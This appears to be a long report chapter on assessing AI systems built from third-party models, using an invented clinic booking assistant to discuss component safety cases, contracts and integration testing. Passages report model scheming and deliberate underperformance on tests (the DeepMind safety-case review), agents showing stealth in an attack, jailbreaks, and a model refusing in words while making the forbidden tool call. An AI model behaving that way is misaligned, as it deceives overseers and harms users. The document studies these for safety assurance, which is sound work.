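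Providers can also withhold a model entirely. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Integrators therefore should not count on a future upgrade to fix a weakness in their current product.

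### When the weights are open

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, such as refusal training, and a user can weaken those by training the model further. The developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Safety training is not a strong barrier, even in models available only through an API. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also discuss machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Whether the removal lasts is an open problem, and they warn that reversible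 safeguards can give decision-makers unjustified confidence. This matters more for open-weight models, which have no outer safeguards to back up those built into the model.

Open weights help an assessor because the integrator can keep a copy of the exact file it tested and compute its hash, which solves the problem of the unknown version in the booking assistant's inventory. But the integrator also takes over filtering and monitoring. This could be a reasonable trade for a clinic's appointment queue, because the main hazard there is an honest mistake.

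### Documents and incident reports

Developers can also help governments, other companies and civil society protect themselves by giving them information, tools and capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues call this ecosystem-level mitigation and discuss two forms of it, documentation and the reporting of serious incidents.

Documentation includes model cards, which describe a model's intended use, performance and known failures. There are similar cards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools. These documents vary widely in content and quality. In the studies that Ziosi and colleagues review, authors filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An integrator most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because it has to judge whether the provider tested anything like the integrator's own use. The clinics that depend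 on the integrator have the same difficulty if it publishes a list of features but no test results.

General templates also miss what particular fields need. For example, Ziosi and colleagues say that a widely used template for describing datasets doesn't meet the requirements for medical data. They leave open how to design documents that measurably reduce risk as well as increase transparency. One practical test is whether a document could change a decision. If provider A wrote that its model often treats a blank history as a healthy one, the integrator would send requests with blank histories to a receptionist. A general statement that the model may make mistakes wouldn't change how the integrator handles requests.

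Incident reporting has more basic problems. Organisations do not share a definition of a reportable incident, and public databases record incidents in incompatible formats, so it is hard to connect several reports with one model or failed safeguard. Mandatory reporting exists mainly in the EU, so elsewhere developers' own failures tend to go unreported. Reports also miss harms that build up slowly. For example, if the assistant delayed a few patients at each clinic every month, each delay might seem too ordinary to report.

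When reports do arrive, few lead to any visible correction. Ziosi and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as requiring reports to state what has been done about the damage, preparing emergency procedures for returning to an earlier version, and setting up channels for alerting implementers, vendors and regulators to critical weaknesses. They also warn that a growing volume of reports could overwhelm regulators.

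Ziosi and colleagues class both ecosystem problems as failures of implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what should be done but have not done it well. Several of the problems they list for the safeguards around a model are harder. For instance, nobody has established how to keep guardrails, the rules that block or redirect unsafe behaviour, matched to real risks while models and their uses change quickly. They caution against reading a short list of problems, like the one for the ecosystem, as a sign that an area is in good order, because researchers may not have explored it enough to describe its problems.

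### Should developers look further?

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping their frameworks narrow. A provider sees the text that reaches its model, but not the clinic's queue or the patient waiting in it. It can't inspect every connector, and it has no authority over how receptionists work. Anthropic also wants its policy to stay focused on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk, and a developer that promised to assess every customer's product would probably assess most of them badly.

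The usual reply is that only the provider can see patterns across its customers. Suppose an update to model A makes it slightly worse at recognising urgency in messages from people who play down their symptoms. Fifty integrators each notice two or three odd results a month and attribute them to chance. Together they have more than a hundred, enough to justify an investigation. The integrators can't see one another's results, but all the requests went to model A.

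This reply is right about the provider's position but somewhat overstates how much the provider can see. Unless the integrators reported what happened to the patients, the provider would see a hundred requests that its model classified as routine without knowing that they were urgent. It may also have agreed to delete customers' data quickly, or have no access to traffic that runs through a cloud host. Anthropic examined part of this problem in an internal report, completed by April 2026, on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. A cloud host may also have a wide view, since it may serve several providers' models and could notice a fault that affects them all.

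The argument from patterns therefore supports a more limited duty than assessing every product. A provider could collect failure reports from its customers, look for common causes and warn everyone who uses the affected version. It could also announce classifier changes before they take effect and state which safeguards apply on each cloud. None of this requires the provider to know how a clinic runs its appointments. The booking assistant's integrator could ask both providers for these things now and record anything they refuse to provide as unknown in its inventory.

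## The safety evidence an integrator needs from a model provider

A component safety case is a safety case for one part of a system, written so that others can use it in the safety cases for their own products. The booking assistant's integrator would like one for each of its two models, but frontier developers do not supply them. Makers of industrial sensors, car chips and railway signals have long sold parts for systems they never see. The documents they write for customers are a reasonable template for what an AI provider could offer.

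### Parts for systems the maker does not know

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic equipment that keeps a process safe, such as the sensor and valve that stop a chemical tank from overflowing. The integrator, unlike the sensor's maker, knows what else is in the safety system, what is in the tank, and who will be on site to inspect the sensor. But the integrator can't see inside the sensor and needs the maker to explain how it fails. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, explains how the maker passes on this information in a document called the safety manual.

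A safety manual identifies the exact version of the part and the applications its maker intended. It lists the ways the part can fail, how often the maker expects each failure, and which ones the part detects itself. It also covers configurations, restrictions on use, maintenance and how to report a fault. For software, failure rates matter less than the interfaces, the computing resources, the state the program falls back to after a fault, and the assumptions its designers made. The maker must justify the claims in the manual.

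The maker of a component can describe how it fails but often can't say whether the failure is dangerous, because that depends on where the component is used. A model that marks too many requests as urgent would annoy the clinics' receptionists, but on an ambulance line the same fault could send the last free crew to someone with a cold.

IEC 61508 requires a safety manual but not a certificate. The 61508 Association warns that a certificate's figures may describe only the best case, and that a part with a certificate but no manual does not comply with the standard. The safety level on the certificate is only the highest the part can support, because under the standard safety levels apply to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve.

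ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a similar arrangement for a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers develop without a particular vehicle in mind. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe it in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The developers make assumptions about the vehicle, the equipment around the part and the safety requirements the part must meet, then design the part to fit them. Whoever later installs the part compares the real vehicle with those assumptions. Their example is software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position, which the manufacturer reuses in two construction machines.

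Microchip, a chip maker, publishes a safety manual for devices it sells in this way, and integrators must fulfil every assumption of use in it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires them to verify the assumptions as well. If an assumption doesn't fit the new system, the next step is an impact analysis, according to Renesas, another chip maker. Šljivo and colleagues write that the integrator can then modify the part, replace it, or redesign the system around it, for instance by adding software that converts the part's signals.

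Under EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, the supplier's safety case includes safety-related application conditions. These are rules for using the product safely, such as a maximum interval between inspections. A company that builds the product into a larger system must show in its own safety case that it fulfils each condition, or pass the condition on to its own customer. A relay maker's condition can be passed on in this way to the railway that employs the maintenance crew.

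| Standard | What the supplier writes | What the user must then show |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (electronic safety equipment) | A safety manual with the part's intended use, failure behaviour, configurations, restrictions and maintenance | The version and configuration suit this safety function, and the site respects the restrictions |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | The assumptions about the vehicle behind the part's design | Each assumption holds in the real vehicle, or a change makes up for it |
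| EN 50129 (railway signalling) | Safety-related application conditions, inside the product's safety case | The larger system fulfils each condition or hands it to the next user |

### The assume-guarantee contract

Computer scientists call the logic behind these documents an assume-guarantee contract. A component provides a guarantee G as long as an assumption A about its surroundings holds, and the integrator has to prove A. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes this as

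⟨⟨A⟩⟩ C ⟨⟨G⟩⟩

where C is the component. C may rely on A at every step and must maintain G at every step. In the paper's toy example, one can prove that a program called a resource manager keeps a system consistent if one assumes that no resource manager ever aborts. If one does abort, the proof no longer applies. The system might still stay consistent, but nobody has shown it.

Contracts also connect components. If component 1's guarantee G₁ implies component 2's assumption A₂, the integrator gets component 2's guarantee G₂ without further work. Otherwise, G₂ does not follow from the contracts, even if both suppliers fulfilled them.

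In this invented example, provider A publishes a contract for model A. The contract guarantees that the model marks at least 99 of every 100 urgent requests as urgent, on the conditions that requests are in English and that each arrives with the clinic's record of the patient's history.

The integrator can show that it meets the language condition. A filter in its software checks the language of every request and sends any that isn't in English to a receptionist. In a trial with 400 requests in other languages, none reached model A. The integrator records the trial, the version of the filter and the name of the person who maintains it.

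The integrator can't show that it meets the history condition. Supplier R guarantees that the records connector replies within five seconds in the correct format. The connector does this, but sometimes by sending a blank history after a timeout, which breaks model A's condition. The 99 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to the assistant as built. Model A might still sort requests with blank histories well, but the integrator would have to find that out itself.

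The simplest repair is to make the connector report "history unavailable" and to send requests with missing history to a receptionist. Every request that reaches model A then meets the condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that components in general report an unknown or degraded state openly, because an error can fit an interface's format and still ruin the reasoning that follows.

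Somebody also has to be responsible for the timeout. Under the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a specification for industrial communication, the vendor, the integrator or both may be responsible for implementing one timing limit and for the reaction to an error. Shared responsibility would be a poor arrangement for the booking assistant, because supplier R chose to return a blank history without knowing how model A would respond to it, and the integrator made no decision at all.

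The clinics' record-keeping matters too, because a late entry leaves the history incomplete. The integrator could follow the railway practice and pass on a condition of its own, such as requiring clinics to enter new diagnoses within two working days.

### What a formal proof covers

For ordinary software, contracts can give very strong results. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents a method for libraries written in C. The method established memory safety, meaning that code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for 259 functions. A program that calls a library and follows its protocol can't trigger a runtime error in the library in any execution, including ones that nobody tested. A computer checked the proofs.

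A model's behaviour fits this scheme badly. "At least 99 of every 100" is a claim about a population of requests, so the next component can't use it to determine whether a particular request is one of the 99. The rate also depends on which requests arrive, so an integrator can't treat it as a fixed property of model A in the way that memory safety is a property of a C function.

Šljivo and colleagues distinguish strong contracts, whose assumptions must always hold, from weak ones, which add a guarantee for particular surroundings. Suppose provider A offered two weak contracts, one with a miss rate of 1 per cent when the history is present and one with 10 per cent when it is blank. If t is the share of urgent requests that arrive with a blank history, the overall miss rate is

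(1 − t) × 1% + t × 10%

The records connector times out on 4 per cent of all requests, so the integrator sets t at 4 per cent and gets 1.36 per cent. But the connector is slowest for patients with long records, and those patients are more often seriously ill. It might time out on 15 per cent of urgent requests, which would give 2.35 per cent. The first result would then be far too low, even if the provider's two figures and the arithmetic were right, because the integrator used the timeout rate for all requests instead of the rate for urgent ones.

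Researchers are trying to adapt contracts to this kind of uncertainty. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a machine-learning component a separate contract for each situation and updates the degree of belief in each guarantee as data accumulate. The results could in principle feed into the assumptions of other components, but the evaluation covers only single components. Zheng and colleagues regard contracts for such components as records of what engineers assume and intend, not as formal guarantees by themselves. When engineers combine probabilistic guarantees, they have to keep each guarantee's assumptions about the data, and Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence as an open research problem.

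Another approach is to prove things about an AI system's actions instead of about the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the designated consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. These limits hold even if a malicious email takes over the agent, as long as the Airlock works and the descriptions of the tools are accurate.

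Some judgements, such as whether a hotel is good, have no formula, so the two parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and treat the model's rating as the truth. The proof therefore does not show that the hotel is good. The booking assistant's integrator could use the same method to prove that the software never files a request as routine without a recorded verdict from both models. That would deal with outages in which a model gives no answer, but it would not have helped the woman with the sore patch, because both models returned wrong verdicts.

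### Google DeepMind's scheming-inability case

There are very few published safety cases for AI models that an integrator could try to reuse. Google DeepMind released one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. An inability argument is attractive because it works whatever aims the model has.

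The argument is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning that it knew what it was and how people were using and overseeing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, so it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they are. Six reviewers worked on the case about a day a week for three months, with little involvement from Google DeepMind. They praised its clear published argument and the release of its tests, but could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

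The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of the usual checks. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case alone undermines the supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm.

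The evidence for the second premise came from tests on stand-in tasks, and the reviewers found that it only weakly supported the claim about real deployments. The results for the human comparison group were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison between model and people reversed. A model that recognised the tests might also have performed badly on purpose.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues then tried to use Google DeepMind's safety case as a customer would. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants engineers to write robot software faster with a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. The agent writes and changes code by itself. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code that people write, so its safety team looks only at the risks the agent might add.

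Four participants with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the scenario for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. Some played domain experts who built the safety argument, and others played the manager who decided on it. The trial mainly tested a way of checking whether decision-makers understand the safety cases they approve. The question of reuse arose because RobotCorp needed evidence about the model and Google DeepMind had published some.

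The safety case did not transfer, partly because it covered deployment inside Google. Google DeepMind could assume that its own oversight existed and worked well, but a customer buys the model without that oversight. In the language of contracts, the customer receives C but not A. Barrett and colleagues argue that the case was presented as an inability case but was really a control case, which relies on safeguards around the model. The external reviewers also could not tell whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind's researchers or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

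The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. Google DeepMind had not quantified "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. RobotCorp's limits were a loss of $10 million, no deaths, and at most one casualty. A robot arm that killed one worker would exceed those limits without contradicting Google DeepMind's claim as the reviewers interpreted it.

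Finally, the case had unresolved defeaters that both its authors and the reviewers had identified, including significant ones that the trial team found no way to mitigate.

RobotCorp's team therefore built a case that relied mainly on its own safeguards, such as checks on the agent's code and physical limits on what a robot can do. The team dropped the inherited assumption that oversight which works on human employees will work equally well on an AI system, because no measurement could have confirmed or refuted it. By the end, the team had also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the safeguards and evidence that a later deployment decision would need.

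The resulting case is a sketch, with most of the evidence marked "to be gathered". The team sets a target probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, but does not derive that figure from anything. It reserves half for human malice and divides the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. It then assigns all of the scheming share to harm through the robots' code, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly to the company's other systems. The team acknowledges that it had not yet settled this last division.

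Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the review and the trial, so the trial is not independent confirmation of the review's criticisms. The trial was also a role-play with no real company, so it can't show how often integrators run into such problems. But anyone can find the mismatches in setting and threshold without the role-play, by comparing Google DeepMind's claim with the needs of a robot maker.

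### What providers should ship and what they ship now

Barrett and colleagues conclude that providers should treat their models as components of other people's systems and supply evidence suited to that use. They ask providers to state explicitly the conditions of use and the duties these place on the integrator. They also ask for an analysis of how the model fails and how someone might attack it, with reliability figures that let an integrator judge how much each failure matters. Finally, they ask for capability results that an integrator can use to decide how strong an opponent its safeguards must withstand. Each result should apply to an identified configuration, so that the integrator knows when a change to the model calls for new checks.

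Customers today usually get a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Cards vary a lot, so the table compares the list with a typical card.

| What Barrett and colleagues ask for | What a system card typically contains | What the booking assistant's integrator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use and the integrator's duties | Intended and prohibited uses, general cautions | Whether any result assumes a complete history or a particular language |
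| Failure modes, routes of attack and reliability figures | Known weaknesses, refusal rates, jailbreak tests, scores on public benchmarks | What model A does with a blank field, and how often |
| Capability results for an identified configuration | Results for a named model, often with the provider's own instructions and tools | Whether the results hold for its version, instructions and connectors |

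The card is most useful for the last item, because developers already measure capabilities in detail. It is weakest on conditions of use. A developer that tests a model on medical questions has to decide how much background to include with each one, which means making an assumption about the model's surroundings. Somebody at the company knows what that assumption was, so writing it down would take little effort, and it would let the integrator judge whether the score applies to requests with a blank history.

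Cards can also contain assumptions about future models. According to Barrett and colleagues, the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds, which give early warning of a critical level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. This may be a sensible way to schedule tests, but an integrator needs the opposite rule. When the model changes, earlier results should no longer count unless the provider shows that they still hold.

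### Whether a general-purpose model can have a useful component case

The best component case for an integrator would be an inability case that assumes nothing about oversight, because the integrator would then have almost nothing to prove. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such arguments will remain available for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The external reviewers add that developers are working to increase some of the abilities that the argument requires the model to lack, because a model that understands its situation is a better product.

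An alignment case would meet the same need by arguing that a model will not cause harm because it has no harmful aims, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case. That leaves a control case, which a provider can't fully supply with the model because much of it depends on safeguards at the customer's site. For harm from scheming, then, a provider can probably give the integrator material for a safety argument but not a finished one.

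The booking assistant's main hazard, by contrast, is an accidental error with a short message, and evidence about stealth wouldn't help with that. The integrator needs error rates for a narrow task under stated conditions. A provider can't measure these for every task, but like the makers of car parts, it could assume a use and state the assumption. It could do this for a few common tasks, such as sorting short messages by urgency, and customers with other tasks could at least see how far theirs differed.

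Much of the evidence an integrator needs doesn't depend on its particular task. Every customer would benefit from knowing what a model tends to do when a field is empty, a tool returns an error, the text is too long, or a classifier blocks the reply. The integrator's instructions will change this behavior somewhat, so it would still need to run its own tests, but the provider's results would help it decide what to test. A provider may reasonably hesitate to publish details of attacks that work, but it could share them with customers in confidence.

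A useful component case therefore seems possible if the provider limits its claim to how a specific version fails, and at about what rates, on a specific kind of task under specific conditions. Providers cannot yet support a claim that a general-purpose model is safe wherever a customer puts it, and none of the older industries makes such a claim about its parts either.

Until providers offer something of this kind, the booking assistant's integrator can write the contract itself and ask provider A to confirm or correct it. If provider A won't confirm a condition, the integrator records it in the safety case as an open defeater. The integrator can still proceed without a component case, just as engineers under IEC 61508 can justify uncertified parts. The 61508 Association expects those engineers to collect data from the installed system and correct any estimates that prove too optimistic.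 For model A, that means checking a sample of the requests the model files as routine, at all 200 clinics, from the first week.

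## Testing the assembled system

Even if both model providers sent the booking assistant's integrator a good component safety case, the integrator would still have to test the finished product, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose the messaging connector cuts every message at 500 characters, as its manual states (like everything about the assistant, this is invented). A patient uses 500 characters to describe his back pain, then adds that he has lost feeling between his legs, which can mean he needs emergency surgery. The cut falls at the end of a sentence, so nothing shows that text is missing. Model A receives only the description of back pain and classifies it as routine, and model B's output agrees.

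The connector's supplier had expected integrators to warn patients about the limit, while the integrator had expected the connector to reject long messages. Each had some reason to rely on the other, so no patient ever saw a warning.

Small errors also accumulate. A request to the assistant goes through six steps, from receiving the message to sending the reply. If each step handles 99 per cent of requests correctly, all six go right for only about 94 per cent of requests (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94), assuming that errors at different steps are independent and that no step corrects an error made at another.

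*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that the safety of a system of AI agents can't follow from the safety of the individual agents. The same reasoning applies to date formats. A calendar connector might come in two versions, one that writes 6 May as 06/05 and one that writes it as 05/06, and the booking software might come in two versions, one for each format. The matching pairs work, so a certifier who examines parts one at a time has to pass all four parts to allow those pairs. But this also allows the mismatched pairs, which can turn an urgent appointment on 6 May into one on 5 June. The problem is easy to fix for dates, because the certificate can name the format and the integrator can check that the two parts match. It is much harder to write down everything about one AI model that another relies on.

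### Cascades

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. These effects can amplify, dampen or cancel each other.

The main example is a chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's server receives a crisis plan, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. The outside service arguably made a mistake, but its input included the messages the database had added, and every later step made the consequences more serious.

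Neumann and Singh look at cascades from two viewpoints. From the component viewpoint, they follow the data and identify what each component does to it. A component may add information, change how the model behaves, bring in the user's history and preferences, remove material or change the format. From the stakeholder viewpoint, they identify who controls each component and who can see it. In a customer-service chatbot, for example, one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a developer adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's conversations personalise it. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, each party can inspect only its own part.

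What counts as a component depends on who is looking. An outside auditor may see a content-moderation API as one component, while the people who run it see a model, several filters, a queue for human review and settings for each customer. An integrator that buys the service has to test it as a single unit and may never learn which of those parts changed.

Tests of a finished product include everything around the model, but Neumann and Singh point out that these tests often show a failure without showing where it began. The integrator can reduce this problem by recording every component's inputs and outputs during a test. With such a record, finding that the message about the bad back had lost its ending would take a few minutes. Neumann and Singh argue from hypothetical cases and report no experiment, so their paper can't establish how often cascades do harm.

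### Experiments on scaffolds, retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

Researchers measure how a model's surroundings affect its answers by asking it the same questions in different setups. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models in four setups and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and poorly judged refusals.

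A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for instance by calling the model several times. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The second adds a critic, which is the same model instructed to look for unsafe or false statements. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers without a scaffold and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

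| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three tests only) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Averaged over all models, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. But the effects differed greatly between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

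Part of the loss under map-reduce came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the options when it split the questions up. Gringras put the options back in a follow-up with 200 questions and five models. Four of the models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. As with the booking assistant's blank history, information disappeared between two steps and the model answered anyway.

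Gringras also found that asking the same question in open-ended form instead of multiple choice changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the two forms needed different scoring methods. An integrator that compares a provider's multiple-choice score with its own free-text results may therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the text a model processes, as the booking assistant does with patient histories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put 346 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. Each model answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless articles. When the articles included the answer, the share of harmful questions that the models answered correctly rose from 6.4 to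 41.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 15.9 to 82.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5. Articles on the same topic that lacked the answer had mixed effects on how harmful the responses were. All five models were safest with the random articles, so extra text alone did not make them less safe.

An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results partly support this, since Phi-4 ranked first both with and without retrieval. But Qwen ranked third of five without documents and last when the articles contained the answer. It is therefore reasonable to use a ranking of models tested without retrieval to draw up a shortlist, but not to make the final choice.

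Access to tools seems to weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that process images and text, with and without tools, on three sets of harmful requests. With tools, the rate at which they failed to refuse rose for every model on every set, by 5.7 points on average. A model may also refuse in words and still take the action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) varied the system prompt (the integrator's standing instructions to the model). When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 harmful requests in text but made the forbidden tool call anyway in 211 of those cases. Testers of the booking assistant should therefore check the calendar after each test as well as the assistant's reply.

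Integrators often fine-tune the model itself, so they also need to know how this affects safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two general models with versions that had further medical training. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. Of five families of medical models, one was consistently safer than its base models, three were less safe, and in the other the effect depended on model size. Neither study supports the assumption that a medical model is the safer choice for a clinic.

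Most of these experiments measured refusals, bias or truthfulness, and none measured how often a system missed urgent messages in a clinic's inbox. So the integrator can't apply a correction factor from them to its own product. It has to run its own tests and needs a way to decide what to test for.

### Finding hazards at the interfaces

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses that matter and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. For each control action, they work out what happens if it is missing, occurs when it shouldn't, comes too early, too late or out of order, stops too soon, or goes on too long.

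In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved and all three tools work as intended, but the email reveals the treatment.

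The analysis starts by identifying the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy and the colleagues value timely news, so leaks of private information and late notices both count as losses. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Here the emails must leave out private reasons, and the agent must tell every attendee about a change promptly.

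Doshi and colleagues next turn the requirements into rules that a program can enforce. One rule keeps all details of an event from people who aren't attending it, and another requires that every change be directly followed by one email to each attendee. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and, depending on the rule, block it, require a further call, let it through or ask the user. They checked a formal model of this design with software that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software soon found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none when the rules were included. However, they had only planned the program that would enforce the rules in a working product, and it would depend on accurate labels for what is private.

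In HAZOP, the method that found the blank history, a small team takes one flow at a time, states what should happen there, and then applies a set of prompts called guide words. In the flow between the model and the calendar, the model should mark a request as urgent, and the integrator's software should then query the calendar connector for free slots, book one for the same day and wait for confirmation.

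| Guide word | What goes wrong | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No same-day slots are left, so the connector returns an empty list | The software books the next free appointment, in three weeks | Fill a test calendar and send urgent requests |
| Late | The confirmation arrives after the software has stopped waiting | The software books again; one patient holds two urgent slots and the next patient gets none | Delay confirmations by 30 seconds |
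| Wrong | One clinic labels its rapid-access slots "R", and the software reads "R" as routine | The patient gets an ordinary appointment | Run the labels of all 200 clinics through the software |
| More | The connector returns 400 free slots, and the software reads only the first 50, all routine | The software never finds the urgent slot | Load a test calendar with hundreds of slots |

In all four rows, the models sorted the request correctly. A test that measured only sorting would count all four as successes while a patient waited three weeks. The integrator should therefore widen its definition of the hazard, "an urgent request filed as routine", to include any urgent request that ends in a routine appointment or no appointment.

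HAZOP is quick to learn, but teams use it to look for departures from what the designers intended. They could easily approve the email about the treatment, because the right message reached the right people on time. STPA is more likely to catch that problem because it starts with the loss of privacy. It takes more work, and an analyst can still leave out a person or a loss. For a product as small as the booking assistant, an assessor could reasonably run STPA once over the whole system and HAZOP on each link. Neither method gives the probability of any failure.

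### Choosing which configurations to test

The assistant can run in different configurations. If the integrator is considering both the March and September versions of model A, each of the three connectors can be on or off, and the system prompt can be old or new, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. Five two-way settings give 40 pairs, such as "September version with the records connector off", and six tests are enough to include them all. (With the messaging connector off, the testers load the requests from a file.)

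| Test | Model A | Calendar | Records | Messaging | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | On | On | On | Old |
| 2 | September | On | On | Off | New |
| 3 | September | Off | On | On | New |
| 4 | September | Off | Off | On | Old |
| 5 | March | Off | Off | Off | Old |
| 6 | March | On | Off | Off | New |

The five settings also form 80 triples, and these six tests cover only 55 of them. One missing triple is the September version with the records connector off and the new prompt. Suppose the new prompt tells model A not to ask patients for anything the clinic already knows. The March version still flags a missing history, and so does the September version under the old prompt. But the September version follows the new prompt literally and sorts the request without a history. All six tests miss this failure, which appears in the first week of use.

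*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this kind in AI agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. In a simple illustration from the paper, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the bank accounts on file, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

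Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and combined updates to different components. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe and still useful in its original form and with each update alone. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed. On two broader sets, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 failed. They then tested triples in which every single update and every pair had passed, and 18 of 716 failed, so a team that tested only pairs would have missed these failures. The rates all come from one model and vary too much between sets of tasks to give a sensible estimate for another product.

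With only 32 combinations, the integrator should probably run them all. Covering pairs becomes more valuable as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 combinations, but six tests can still cover every pair. The integrator can then add tests for the triples it marked as dangerous in its hazard analysis, starting with those in which the records connector is off.

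### How much a clean result supports

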